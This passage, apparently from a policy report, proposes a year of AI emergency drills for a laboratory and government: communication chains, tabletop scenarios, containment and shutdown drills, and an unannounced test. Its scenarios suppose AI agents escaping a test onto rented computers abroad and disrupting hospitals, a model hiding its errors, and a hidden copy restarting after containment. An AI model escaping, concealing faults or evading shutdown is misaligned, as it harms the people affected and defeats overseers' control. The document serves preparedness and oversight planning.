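Someone who attended every session would spend 31 hours on exercises in the year, plus the time needed for repairs. Few people would need to attend them all.

The generic core of the programme would be a monthly drill in which a duty officer at the laboratory receives an odd report and has to get it to a counterpart in government and to someone who can pause a model. Some drills would take place at night or on a weekend. The evaluator would then ask the last person in the chain what has happened and what is still uncertain. Officials could borrow a target from CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that CRITIC cut delivery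 times to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. The State Department's exercises aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

This kind of communication failed at OpenAI and in Manchester. There is less evidence that practice prevents such failures, but monthly timings would at least show whether these two organisations were improving.

**Varied scenarios.** Four of the five tabletops cover every combination of any two of these features:

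| Does someone intend harm? | Is there visible damage at the start? | Can the laboratory cut the model off? | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Patients have a new disease, and police find that its makers used the laboratory's model |
| Yes | No | No | A foreign state has copied the laboratory's best model but has not used it |
| No | Yes | No | Agents that escaped from a test are running on rented computers abroad and disrupting hospitals |
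| No | No | Yes | A model that does research inside the laboratory may be hiding its errors, and two teams disagree about the evidence |

In the first scenario, participants can cut off the model but must still deal with an epidemic. In the fourth, they must decide whether there is an emergency at all, a decision that Robot Insurgency did not require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that began similarly, with participants receiving ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading laboratory.

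In the fifth tabletop, a senior official or executive tries to use the laboratory's AI to seize power. Participants cannot rely on the usual chain of command, because the person at the top may be responsible. The organisers should therefore invite legislators, judges and members of the laboratory's board, who might never attend an ordinary emergency exercise.

The experiment with airline pilots suggests that varied practice helps mainly when a new problem involves a familiar principle. The five scenarios should therefore share a few principles, such as checking the first explanation against new evidence and settling early who can stop the system.

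**Technical drills.** In April, on-call staff read ten short case files based on real logs, some of them harmless, and decide whether to carry on, call someone or stop the system. As a checklist, they could use the seven warning signs proposed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which include scheming, manipulation and deception. Evaluators count false alarms as well as missed dangers, because a laboratory that stopped every odd test would soon ignore its rule. The main reason for this drill is OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a test continue, although one decision is little evidence of how often staff would make the same mistake.

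In August, engineers cut off a test copy of a deployed model, check that nothing is still running, and restore it. Meanwhile, government lawyers work out what they could order if the company refused. Officials also call a hospital that uses the model and ask how staff would manage without it. The Mengesha pilot provides some support for practising containment. Gruetzemacher's distinction suggests running the drill twice. In the second run, a hidden copy restarts when the engineers lift the restrictions.

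In October's drill, responders analyse the log of an old attack with their usual AI tools for two hours, then continue without them. They will probably not finish the analysis without AI, but they can still learn which parts of the work to do first. GovEvents' *AI Interrupted* advertises a precedent, a three-hour tabletop in June 2026 where organisations from several sectors tested how well they could keep working when AI was disrupted.

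The results on chemical equipment in Israel's hospitals suggest that technical drills may help with only a few emergencies. That is a reason to hold only three of them and to choose tasks that several scenarios require.

The unannounced test takes place on a Saturday in November, and only one person in each organisation knows the date beforehand. It starts with an alert that looks like an ordinary software fault. An hour later, a second report contradicts the first, and the government's duty officer has to hand over to a deputy. Nobody touches a model that the public is using. An agreed code word marks every real message, so that participants don't mistake a real emergency for part of the test, as they might have done on 11 September 2001.

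The case for this test comes mainly from RAND's unannounced hospital exercises and the experiments that surprised pilots. Managers should use the test to find faults, not to measure how prepared they are, because the result depends heavily on who is on duty.

Each fault needs a deadline and a named person responsible for repairing it, and the two organisations can check on the next monthly call whether the repair works. Otherwise they could leave known faults uncorrected, as officials did after Exercise Alice and Winchester Accord. If money runs short, organisers should drop one of the tabletops before cutting the repair months.

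The laboratory may hesitate to reveal its faults to a government that could later sue it. Hodgson and colleagues recommend that cyberattack exercises lead to agreed requirements and protections for sharing information. The two organisations could negotiate similar terms before the first exercise, although a promise from one agency might not bind a state prosecutor.

The organisers should also decide in advance what would make them change the programme. For example, if the laboratory detected a serious attempt to steal its weights, they could replace September's tabletop with a detailed rehearsal of the response to such a theft, covering which computers to disconnect, which allies to call, and what to tell the state they suspect.
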